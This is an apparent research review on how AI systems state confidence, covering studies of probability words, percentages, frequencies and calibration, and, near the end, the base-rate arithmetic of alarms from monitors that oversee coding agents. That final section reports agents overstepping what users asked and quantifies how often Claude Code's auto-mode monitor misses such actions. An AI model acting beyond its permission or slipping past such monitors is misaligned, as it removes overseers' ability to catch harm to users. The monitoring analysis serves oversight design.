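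Numbers can also be vague, as in "a 60 to 80% chance". Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) work on getting language models to state such ranges in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. However, Dhami and Mandel report that some readers mistake one end of a range for the most likely value. In one experiment, nearly half of the participants who saw a range waited for more information, even though waiting was costly and they already had a best estimate.

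Vague wording can also reduce trust. The Royal Society's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes an experiment on COVID statistics with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. A numeric range made people trust the figure slightly less but did not affect their trust in its source. Saying that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust in both the figure and its source.

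The argument from honesty is the strongest, but it applies to an AI system only if the system has no usable estimate. If a chatbot arrives at 250 mg in 14 of 20 attempts, that count is a fairly precise measure of its internal confidence, and "likely" discards most of that information. Its accuracy may be much less certain, but the chatbot can tell the user this more clearly by saying "nobody has checked how often I am right" than by using a vague word.

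### What the words mean to language models

If a chatbot expresses uncertainty in words, its user needs to know whether those words mean the same thing as when people use them. The findings of three studies from 2026 seem to differ on this.

In a study published in *npj Complexity*, Mayank Kejriwal, Zhisheng Tang and Ke Shen asked several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE-4.0, to put numbers on 17 phrases in dozens of short scenarios. The models differed significantly from people on 13 of the 17, according to Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the researchers' institute. The gap was widest for words in the middle of the scale. People took "likely" to mean about two thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four fifths. Models and people agreed closely on phrases such as "almost certain". GPT-4 was not always closer to people than the older GPT-3.5.

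*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compares 19 models with people on 11 words and reaches a more favourable conclusion. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. But the human average for "possible" is a poor guide, because some people put the word near zero and others near 50%.

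That study also tested whether models use words consistently. The researchers gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the same model what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Always answering "50" would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, sometimes read the scale backwards when it had to explain its answer.

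Duan and colleagues report much larger gaps, but they measured something else. They had models include uncertainty words in their answers, checked whether each answer was right, and fitted a number to each word so that the numbers best predicted which answers were right. The figures for GPT-4o come from science exam questions.

| Phrase | People | Models | What the model's figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
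| possible | 37% | 51% | The meaning that 19 models gave on average |
| likely | about 67% | about 80% | The meaning that GPT-4 often gave |
| almost certain | 92% | 68% | The value that best predicted whether GPT-4o was right |
| very likely | 85% | 36% | The value that best predicted whether GPT-4o was right |

The first two rows show how models interpret a word, and the last two show how well GPT-4o's use of it predicts a right answer. A model can interpret "very likely" as 85%, as people do, and still use it for answers that are usually wrong. A student can likewise understand the phrase and still use it for bad guesses.

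The fitted values are also less reliable than the others. GPT-4o's value for plain "likely" was exactly 0, which taken literally would mean that answers with this wording were never right. That is hard to believe for science exam questions, and probably reflects a small number of cases or the way the method scales its results. The values for words that describe the speaker were much closer to human readings. "I think" had a value of 71%, compared with 63% for people, and "sure" had 84%, compared with 83%. GPT-4o may use first-person wording more reliably, but so few phrases from one dataset are not enough to establish this.

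The findings of the two studies of reading differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that models and people agree near the ends of the scale and that models give higher numbers in between. Statistically significant differences on 13 of 17 phrases can still leave the words in the same order. The studies differ on where the gap is widest. In the *npj Complexity* study, it was widest for words such as "likely" and "probable". In the larger comparison of models, the gap was smaller for those words than for "unlikely" and "improbable", but the extra gap for negative words averaged only 2.1 percentage points and was barely significant. The studies used different models, scenarios and human benchmarks, any of which could explain why their results differ.

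Models give these words higher numbers than people do, so users may underestimate the chances that a model reports. When a model converts the "likely" in a doctor's note into a number, it can overstate the probability the doctor meant, turning 67% into 80%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models also assign a higher number to the same word when they rate the statement it qualifies as true. People do this too, but much less.

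A model's words can still carry useful information. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models (2025)* compared 80 models and found that their wording was better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than the numbers they stated or the probabilities they computed for their next words. Duan and colleagues found wording weaker than the best alternative measures on many tests, but it improved when they replaced the meanings people give the words with fitted ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's wording separated its right and wrong answers worse than chance under the human meanings (a score of 0.41, where guessing gives 0.5) and scored about 0.6 under the fitted ones.

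A developer could therefore translate a model's words into numbers, using a table fitted to that model, and show users the numbers. The table would have to cover the subjects users ask about, because the confidence behind a word such as "likely" can vary greatly between sets of questions.

### Fixed vocabularies with published ranges

Several organizations have tried to standardize what these words mean by publishing a short list that gives each word a range of probabilities. The lists below come from Teigen and from Mandel and Irwin's *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021). The IPCC is the United Nations panel on climate change, and EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority.

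| Term | US intelligence | IPCC | NATO | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (NATO: highly likely) | 80–95% | 90–100% | over 90% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% | 60–90% | 66–90% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% | 10–40% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely (NATO: highly unlikely) | 5–20% | 0–10% | under 10% | 5–10% |

A reader who learned one list of probability words would misread another. American intelligence analysts call an 85% chance "very likely", while NATO analysts call it "likely".

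Publishing a list does little unless the range is next to the word. In the experiment with intelligence reports, Wintle and colleagues measured how far each participant's own range for a word overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for participants who saw only the words, 39% for those who could click on a link to the official table, 40% for those who could hover over a word to see its range, and 66% for those who saw the range in brackets. Only 47% of the people with the link clicked on it. Best guesses also varied less with brackets, especially for "very likely" and "very unlikely".

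Mandel and Irwin objected that this measure penalized people for being precise. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored only 60% agreement, although that range lies inside the official 55–80%. When they counted as an error only the part of a person's range that fell outside the official one, agreement rose, but it was still higher with brackets (82%) than with words alone (51%).

Budescu and colleagues had found the same pattern with sentences from climate reports, but with lower scores. Average overlap was 18.5% when readers had a link to the table and 33.6% when the range was in the text. The scores may be lower partly because the climate panel's ranges overlap, since anything "very likely" is also "likely". *EFSA's Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that some readers even reversed the order of the panel's terms.

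These experiments compare words with and without numbers beside them. A participant who sees "likely (55–80%)" can copy the range, so the number alone may account for the results. The evidence that the word adds anything is weak, and the word may do some harm. Dhami and Mandel cite a study in which people gave higher estimates of a cancer treatment's side effects when they saw a word with the number than when they saw the number alone. In another study, forecasters lost more credibility after a wrong forecast if they had put the word before the number ("unlikely, 20%") than if they had put the number first.

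For a fixed vocabulary to work, the model's estimates must also be good enough to select the right word. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, all the models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, stated confidence above 80% whether their answers were right or wrong. On the American scale, all those answers would be at least "very likely". These models are old, and some newer ones are better calibrated.

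The model must also keep to the list. Human experts find this hard, and Teigen notes that the climate reports repeatedly use "can" and "could", which have no official range. Software could enforce the list by choosing the word that matches the model's numerical estimate, but showing the user that number would be more precise. If "likely" means 55–80% and the dose is "likely" correct, the chance that it is wrong is between 20% and 45%. That range is too wide for some users to decide whether to call the pharmacist.

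Readers have to replace their own meaning of a word with the official one. Designers can make this easier by basing the official ranges on how most people already read the words. Dhami and Mandel report that lists built this way improve agreement but leave it far from complete. Some phrases need little explanation. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* recommends "more likely than not" because its everyday meaning matches its scientific one, though the phrase tells readers only that the chance is above 50%.

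A single scale also doesn't show how good the evidence is. The climate panel therefore rates "confidence", which depends on the evidence and on how far experts agree, separately from "likelihood", which is a probability. According to *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, authors and readers have had persistent trouble understanding how the two scales relate. A chatbot that wrote "likely, with low confidence" would probably confuse its users in the same way, and a plain sentence about the size of its record would be easier to follow.

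Organizations used to expressing uncertainty in words can learn to add numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that began in 2004 to write phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared readers would think someone had calculated the figures, but they got used to the practice. An AI system has no such habits to overcome. If its designers want to keep the familiar word, putting the number first is safest, as in "There is about a 70% chance that the dose is 250 mg, so it is likely but not certain."

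## Experiments that varied how AI advice states its confidence

A user can understand "70%" and still ignore it when deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice. Most research on formats only asks people what a number means or how large it seems. Experiments on AI advice can also measure reliance, which is how far a person's decision follows the advice. A stated confidence should help people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Very few of these experiments have compared percentages with counts.

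### Four displays in a skin cancer test

The most direct comparison comes from Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. They recruited 50 people, mostly young and well educated, with no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Each person looked at 15 photographs of moles, 3 of which were melanomas, and called each one benign or cancerous. They then saw an AI system's answer, which was right for 12 of the 15, and could change their own. Nobody learned the correct answers along the way. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four displays:

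- the AI's answer alone
- the answer with the model's raw confidence, such as "AI Confidence: 82"
- the answer with a calibrated confidence, such as "AI Confidence: 72"
- the answer with a frequency: of 100 similar images, the AI "would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 out of the 72" really are benign

People first disagreed with the AI in 375 of the 750 cases, then switched to its answer in 200 of those. If they paid attention to the AI's stated confidence, they should have switched more often when it was high. The table shows whether they did. A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce a relation this strong.

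| Display | Disagreements | Did switching rise with confidence? | Switched to a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 76 | No (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | 91 | No (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | 105 | No (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 |
| Frequency | 103 | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 |

People who saw the model's confidence as a percentage took no more account of it than people who were not shown it. Only people who saw it as a frequency relied on the AI more when it was more confident. But they followed wrong advice about as often as everyone else and did not feel they understood the display any better.

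The last column is weak evidence that the format makes no difference to errors. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take almost 400 independent cases per display, and the experiment had about 20. One photograph also had a large effect on the cases available. It showed a melanoma that the AI called benign with a raw confidence of 94%. Of the 50 participants, 43 had recognized the cancer on their own, but only 23 still gave the right answer after seeing the AI's answer. Those 43 disagreements are half of all the cases in which people could switch to a wrong answer, and in them a display that made people heed the AI's confidence could only mislead them.

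The positive result has weaknesses too. Only about 13 people saw the frequency display, and each contributed about eight disagreements. The analysis treated these as independent, although one person's choices tend to be similar. Correcting for this would weaken the result, but it would probably still be significant, because the test statistic was 26 and the threshold for significance is 3.8.

The evidence for a difference between the displays is weaker. A clear relation in one group and none in three others does not prove that the groups differ, and Cao and colleagues report no direct test. A later analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same person but pooled the displays. In that analysis, people switched more often when confidence was higher, regardless of display. People who saw the calibrated percentage were the most likely to switch. Their odds of switching were about four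 times those of people who saw the answer alone, but this estimate is very uncertain (1.2 to 14 times).

### What the frequency display counted

The frequency display is worded oddly, which may explain part of the result. Cao and colleagues calculated the two counts from the calibrated confidence, q, in two steps.

1. Of 100 similar images, the AI calls 100 × q benign. With q = 0.72, that is 72.
2. A share q of those really are benign, which gives 100 × q². That is 51.8, and the display rounded it down to 51.

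A classifier normally gives whichever answer it rates as more likely. If it rates each of 100 images as 72% likely to be benign, it will call all 100 benign and be right about 72 of them. The first step would instead be correct for an AI that chose its answer at random, saying "benign" 72% of the time. The simple frequency "72 of 100" would have been shorter and more accurate.

The display resembles a natural frequency, with the 51 among the 72 and the 72 among the 100, but it isn't one in the strict sense because following 100 such images through the system wouldn't produce these counts. Readers also have to divide 51 by 72 to get the chance that the answer is right, which the calibrated percentage gives directly.

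Squaring the confidence also exaggerates the differences between images.

| Calibrated confidence | Percentage display | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| 72% | 72 | 72 | 51 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 36 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the percentage falls by 35 points and the second count by 54, so a participant who looked mainly at that count would have seen a much larger drop than one who looked at a percentage. The frequency display may have worked because its numbers were further apart, not because they were counts.

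Another finding has the same problem. When people's final answer was wrong and the AI had agreed with their first one, their confidence rose by 13 points if they had seen only the AI's answer and by 10 points if they had also seen the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points if they had seen the frequency display. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the frequency display reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to grow surer when others agree. But about two thirds of the mistakes that participants initially shared with the AI concerned one harmless mole, which the AI called cancer with only 64% confidence. At about that confidence, the display's second count would be 41 out of 100, which a hurried reader could take to mean that the AI was probably wrong.

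### A percentage with and without its record

The other comparison used a count that describes a track record. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, Zukerman and Maruf (2024) asked 86 people to imagine living in a retirement village that had bought an AI system to predict heart disease. In each of four cases, participants read a resident's medical details and the AI's prediction with a short explanation, then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to accept the prediction. They rated it again after learning how confident the AI was.

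One group of 29 read only a percentage, such as "the AI is 90% confident". Another 28 read the percentage with a record of the AI's past accuracy, for example that it had been right for 180 (90%) of 200 residents like them. The other 29 read the percentage alone and then with the record. The confidence was either 90% or 65%, and the record covered either 200 or 20 residents.

The level of confidence mattered much more than the format. A confidence of 90% raised people's willingness to accept a prediction by about half a point, and 65% lowered it by a quarter to half a point, so people had evidently assumed a figure higher than 65% before they saw the number. The average change was almost the same in the group that saw the percentage alone (+0.15) as in the separate group that saw the record (+0.10). People who saw both versions were slightly more willing to accept predictions after the second,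 but the difference could easily be chance.

In the group that saw only the version with the record, a record of 200 residents raised acceptance and a record of 20 lowered it. This fits Ferson's finding that people take a larger denominator as a sign of reliability, but the effect did not clearly appear in the group that saw both versions. The large record also always came with either a 90% prediction of heart disease or a 65% prediction of good health, and the small record with either a 65% prediction of heart disease or a 90% prediction of good health. The effect may therefore reflect a difference in how people respond to confidence about good and bad news, rather than the size of the record.

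People who saw only one explanation rated it similarly whether it used counts or a plain percentage, but people who saw both strongly preferred the one with counts. When asked which would help them make a better decision, they chose the one with counts 90 times out of 116 and the plain percentage 10 times.

That preference doesn't show that people like counts better than percentages. The version with counts also gave the percentage, was longer, always came second, and told people that the 200 residents shared their age, blood pressure and blood fats. Any of the added details could have made the explanation seem more complete, and Zukerman and Maruf acknowledge that length could have influenced the ratings.

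More text can also introduce ambiguity. The full sentence in the experiment stated that the AI "correctly predicted that 180 (90%) were at risk". A reader could take this to mean that 180 of the 200 residents were at risk of heart disease, but the researchers meant that the AI had been right about 180 of them.

### Labels, percentages and sources in chatbots

Neither experiment used a chatbot. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots on a much larger scale in *When Should I Trust This?*, but did not test natural frequencies. They first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about what an AI system's "confidence" meant to them. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer,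 so they didn't need to. Several people switched between these meanings during the interview. "85% confident" can therefore make some users more careful and others less careful.

For the experiment, 5,151 American adults who used generative AI each looked at a single screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The researchers compared six displays:

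- no indicator
- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons together with wording such as "Plant experts agree"

The displays had only small effects on trust. Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot least when they saw a percentage. Trust was 0.13 standard deviations higher with labels and 0.16 higher with source icons. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw a label has about a 54% chance of trusting the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw a percentage. None of the three displays differed significantly from no indicator. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the differences between displays disappeared.

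Lower trust does not make percentages a worse format. The trust score averages across people who saw high confidence and people who saw low confidence. If readers take "high" to mean more than 85%, or "low" to mean more than 30%, the labels would produce more trust because they convey more confidence. Other percentages might have given a different result. Some of the answers were also wrong, so more trust was not always better.

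More worryingly, the stated level of confidence had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. The researchers had assigned confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right, so relying on them would not have helped. But participants did not know that, and a stated confidence of 30% should have made them much more doubtful. They may have had little reason to pay attention, since they were looking at one screenshot and had no decision to make. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell more sharply when a wrong answer was stated with high confidence, so overstating confidence may reduce trust in a chatbot later.

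The effect of labels also depends on where their boundaries lie. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to answer customers' emails by picking from replies ranked by an AI system. One group saw a decimal score next to each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. For two emails, the right reply was ranked second.

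| Scores of the first and second replies | Traffic lights | Right with scores | Right with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In the first email, the red light probably discouraged some people from choosing the right reply. In the second, two replies had yellow lights, so the lights gave no reason to prefer either, but one still had a higher score. Two emails are too few to generalize from, especially since they also differed in difficulty. But they show that a label can help by hiding a small difference between options, or do harm by exaggerating a larger one.

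### Calibrated confidence and people's decisions

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibrating a model helps people use it well, using two prediction tasks. In one, 150 people saw a series of rain forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They judged each application, saw the model's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay, and could then revise their judgment. After every case they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model.

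Calibration reduced the forecasts' expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people neither trusted the calibrated model more nor followed its predictions more closely. One likely reason is that the corrections were small. An average error of 6 to 9 percentage points matters over thousands of forecasts, but few people will change their plans because a forecast gives 70% instead of 78%. The raw and calibrated percentages in the skin cancer experiment also differed by only about 8 points on average.

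Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the calibrated numbers for the way people weigh probabilities. According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed, people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability p is

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers reversed the formula, so that a true chance of about 79% was shown as 90%. In both tasks, people's decisions then followed the predictions more closely than with the calibrated numbers, but their reported trust still did not change.

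The adjustment has a serious drawback because it makes the stated numbers inaccurate. Forecasts stated at 90% come true only 79% of the time, so a reader who takes them at face value will be overconfident. The experiment also measured how closely people's decisions followed the predictions, not how good the decisions were. Like the squared counts in the skin cancer experiment, the adjustment moved the displayed numbers further apart. People may respond to any display that makes differences easier to see, and designers could do that honestly, for instance by showing a reliable and an unreliable answer side by side.

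Other experiments found that calibration does matter. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles with advice from an AI system, and well-calibrated confidence scores raised the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence were more likely to follow a wrong answer when the AI was overconfident, and less likely when its confidence was suitably low. These results are compatible with those of Nizri and colleagues, because calibration may do little for the average forecast but help a great deal with the few wrong answers that would otherwise look certain, such as the melanoma that the AI called benign at 94%.

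Overstating confidence on purpose may also help people make better decisions. Nizri and colleagues cite an experiment by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people decided more accurately when the AI sounded surer than it was. This can happen when people give too little weight to advice that is better than their own judgment, as they often do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. The surer people were of their own answer, the less willing they were to switch. Cao and colleagues found the same, and their participants reached 67% accuracy with an AI that was right in 80% of cases.

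But exaggeration pushes people towards the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, and it works only while people don't know about it. Telling people how their own accuracy compares with the AI's would address the underuse more directly, though the 76% figure shows that one such number may not be enough.

### Uncertainty about a whole answer or its parts

A single confidence figure can hide that a chatbot has high confidence in most of its answer but low confidence in one detail. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested uncertainty displays at three levels of detail with 192 people, who judged eight hard medical questions with the help of a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, a second saw a diagram with a figure for each step of the argument, and a third saw red shading on individual words. A fourth group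 saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could check the answers by following links or searching the web.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No significant change | 62% |
| Steps | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Words | 73% | No significant change | 65% |

Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words seemed reliable. The diagram of steps did not change agreement, but people who saw it checked less, and web searches fell from 34% to 25% of questions. Participants seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right.

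The experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the displays also differed in other ways. The uncertainty shown for the whole answer and for each step came from the model's own statements, while the shading came from the probabilities it computed for its next words. A bar, a diagram and a heat map also look very different. A word can have a low probability just because the model could have chosen a synonym, so the shading may often have marked words that gave no reason to doubt the answer.

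Detail about uncertainty seems more useful when people can use it to work out what else they need to know. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, developed a method for showing how much each fact a model used contributes to its uncertainty. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer, and the largest share of its uncertainty came from an entry that recorded only that the man smoked. An oncologist who saw this said doctors would need to know how much he smoked. In a study with medical experts, the breakdown raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones, compared with an uncertainty score alone. A chatbot could do something similar for a drug dose by writing, "I am fairly sure of the usual dose, but I don't know how well your kidneys work."

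Whether a display states confidence or uncertainty may also matter. The uncertainty bar in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* made people less sure of their own answers, while in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a language model's answer with its confidence appeared to make people considerably more sure of theirs. The wording might explain this difference, since "70% sure" draws attention to the chance that an answer is right and "30% uncertain" to the chance that it is wrong, but the tasks also differed.

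### Trust, liking, switching and accuracy

Several of the apparent conflicts between these experiments arise because the researchers measured different things.

| Measure | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Liking | People preferred a percentage with a record to a percentage alone, but only when they saw both |
| Trust | Formats and calibration made little or no difference |
| Stated willingness to accept | It followed the level of confidence in both formats |
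| Switching to the AI's answer | It followed confidence only with the frequency display |
| Accuracy | Calibrated scores helped with logic puzzles, but more detailed displays did not help with medical questions |

How much people like a format is a poor guide to the other measures. Most people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but percentages produced the lowest trust in the experiment. Trust ratings are also hard to interpret. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in Britain rated an AI system's judgments of skin lesions and hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate. Nizri and colleagues found that decisions could change while trust ratings stayed the same.

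The difference between giving a rating and changing an answer may also explain why percentages worked for Zukerman and Maruf but not for Cao and colleagues. People who give a rating straight after reading "90%" or "65%" are prompted to respond to the number, whereas people who switch must give up a judgment they have just made from a photograph. But behaviour isn't always harder to influence. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), a first-person hedge made people less likely to agree with an AI system's answers to medical questions.

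Other differences have more to do with the task. In the rain experiment, people had only the forecast, so they had to use the number or guess. In the skin cancer experiment, they could judge the photographs for themselves. The choice of cases also matters. Ventura and colleagues found that the set of 15 lesions people saw explained far more of the variation in their judgments than what researchers told them about the AI's limitations. Cao and colleagues used only one set of 15, and a single photograph supplied half of their evidence on wrong advice.

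Little evidence thus supports any particular format for AI confidence, and Markus and colleagues call the case for frequencies inconclusive. No published experiment seems to have shown people a language model's answers with the same confidence stated as a percentage and as a count. A fair test would name the same reference class in both versions, for example "80% of answers like this one are right" and "80 of 100 answers like this one are right". It would also need hundreds of participants and many questions, so that one confident mistake could not decide the result.

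## Alarms raised by AI systems and the people who check them

When a chatbot says it is 70% sure of an answer, the user has nothing to calculate, but interpreting an alarm requires a calculation. If an AI monitor flags an action as harmful, the chance that the flag is right depends on the base rate of harmful actions and on the monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate. A positive mammogram poses the same problem, so natural frequencies in the strict sense apply to AI alarms too.

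AI systems that raise alarms are already common. Some mark suspicious areas on X-rays, and others label essays as machine-written. Others monitor AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, for actions such as deleting files that the user wanted to keep.

### What a flag means

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions in a week, and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so it flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 flags, or 4.3%, are correct. An overseer who knows only the hit rate could easily expect most flags to be correct.

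If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions are harmful, the same monitor flags 900 of them and 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Now 900 of the 2,880 flags, or 31%, are correct. The number of false flags has hardly changed, but each flag is about seven times as likely to be correct.

Flags from one real system also mean different things for different groups. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve its actions themselves or use auto mode, which leaves the decision to a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among sessions flagged by a separate safety system, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages alone don't show that auto mode is safer, although Anthropic takes them as evidence that it is. They leave out how many sessions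 of each kind there were and how many of them the system flagged.

Results for unflagged actions need the same care. In the first example, 10 of the 97,912 unflagged actions are harmful, so the monitor is correct on 99.99% of the actions it clears. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9%. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that AI software was correct on 99.8 to 99.9% of the mammograms it cleared, much like radiologists. At one setting, though, the software flagged 14% of standard digital mammograms, while the radiologists flagged 7.2%.

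### Two checks in sequence

The company could add a second check that looks only at flagged actions. If this check passes on 80% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones, 72 real and about 100 false flags remain. When an overseer receives one of these 172 flags, the chance that the action is harmful is 42%, up from 4.3%. However, 28 of the 100 harmful actions now get through instead of 10.

Auto mode's monitor works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has blocked. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. If 100 of every 100,000 actions were harmful, these rates would mean that about 1%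 of the first stage's flags were real, compared with 17% of the flags that remained after the second stage (83 of 483). The 17% miss rate is less certain than the false-alarm rate, because with only 52 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

Natural frequencies help readers interpret the results of two tests if the text follows the population through both. Hoffrage and colleagues asked medical students how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram and a positive ultrasound scan. Of 10,000 women, 100 had cancer. Of these, 80 had a positive mammogram, and 76 of the 80 also had a positive scan. Among the healthy women, 950 had a positive mammogram, and 38 of them also had a positive scan, so 76 of the 114 women with two positive results had cancer. When the problem gave natural frequencies, 38% of the students solved it, compared with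 6% when it gave probabilities. Other students first read a two-page lesson on the simpler problem with one test. Of those who learned and worked with natural frequencies throughout, 81% solved the two-test problem, compared with 22% of those whose lesson taught them to put probabilities into Bayes' rule.

A diagram can improve people's scores even without training. In *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2018) gave 388 medical students problems about breast cancer and HIV. In the first of two studies, students solved 15% of the problems when the counts appeared only as text and 47% when they saw a tree of counts. In the second, they solved 67% when the two relevant branches were coloured and 47% when the other branches were removed. Trees that showed probabilities instead of counts hardly helped.

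The benefit disappears when readers must work out the effect of a second test themselves. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 students the counts for one test and asked about people who had tested positive on it twice. To answer, a student had to turn "8 out of 10" back into 80%, apply that to the 8 people left, and do the same for the false alarms. Only 4.9% of the students answered correctly. Of the 119 who had solved the problem with one test, 12 also solved this one.

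The same students did slightly better with odds (10.6%), although odds were the worse format for a single test (21.6% against 36.2%). To use odds, a reader multiplies them by each test's likelihood ratio. For a positive result, this is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The monitor's ratio is 90% ÷ 2%, or 45, and the second check's is 80% ÷ 5%, or 16. The odds that an action is harmful start at 100 to 99,900 and rise to 72,000 to 99,900 after both checks, which is again a probability of 42%. Analysts who often change the base rate may find odds convenient. For everyone else, the software should do the arithmetic and show the counts after each check.

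### Checks that share mistakes

All these calculations need the second check's error rates for the cases that reach it. Developers may have measured its 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless actions, but the monitor's 1,998 false flags are for actions that looked harmful in some way. A second language model that reads the same record may find them suspicious for the same reason. If it also flags half of them, 999 false flags remain, and only 72 of the 1,071 remaining flags (6.7%) are real. The textbook problems avoid this difficulty by telling students to assume that the tests err independently.

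Errors by different essay detectors can be far from independent. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. Of these essays, 89 were flagged as AI-generated by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have agreed on far fewer essays. A teacher who checked a flag with a second or third detector would often have become more confident in a false accusation. The likely reason, according to HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, is that many detectors look for predictable wording, and careful writers in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words.

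People and monitors can also make the same mistakes. In a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of them. Based on Anthropic's figures for the overlap, the testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). If the errors had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Some commands were evidently hard for both to recognize, and adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

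A second check is more useful if it has evidence that the first one lacked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Asking the user would settle whether they had agreed, whereas another model reading the same conversation might make the same mistake. Developers should measure the second check's error rates on the cases that the first check flags. Anthropic's figures of 0.4% and 17% come from running both stages together, so they already include any mistakes that the stages share.

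### How people respond to flags

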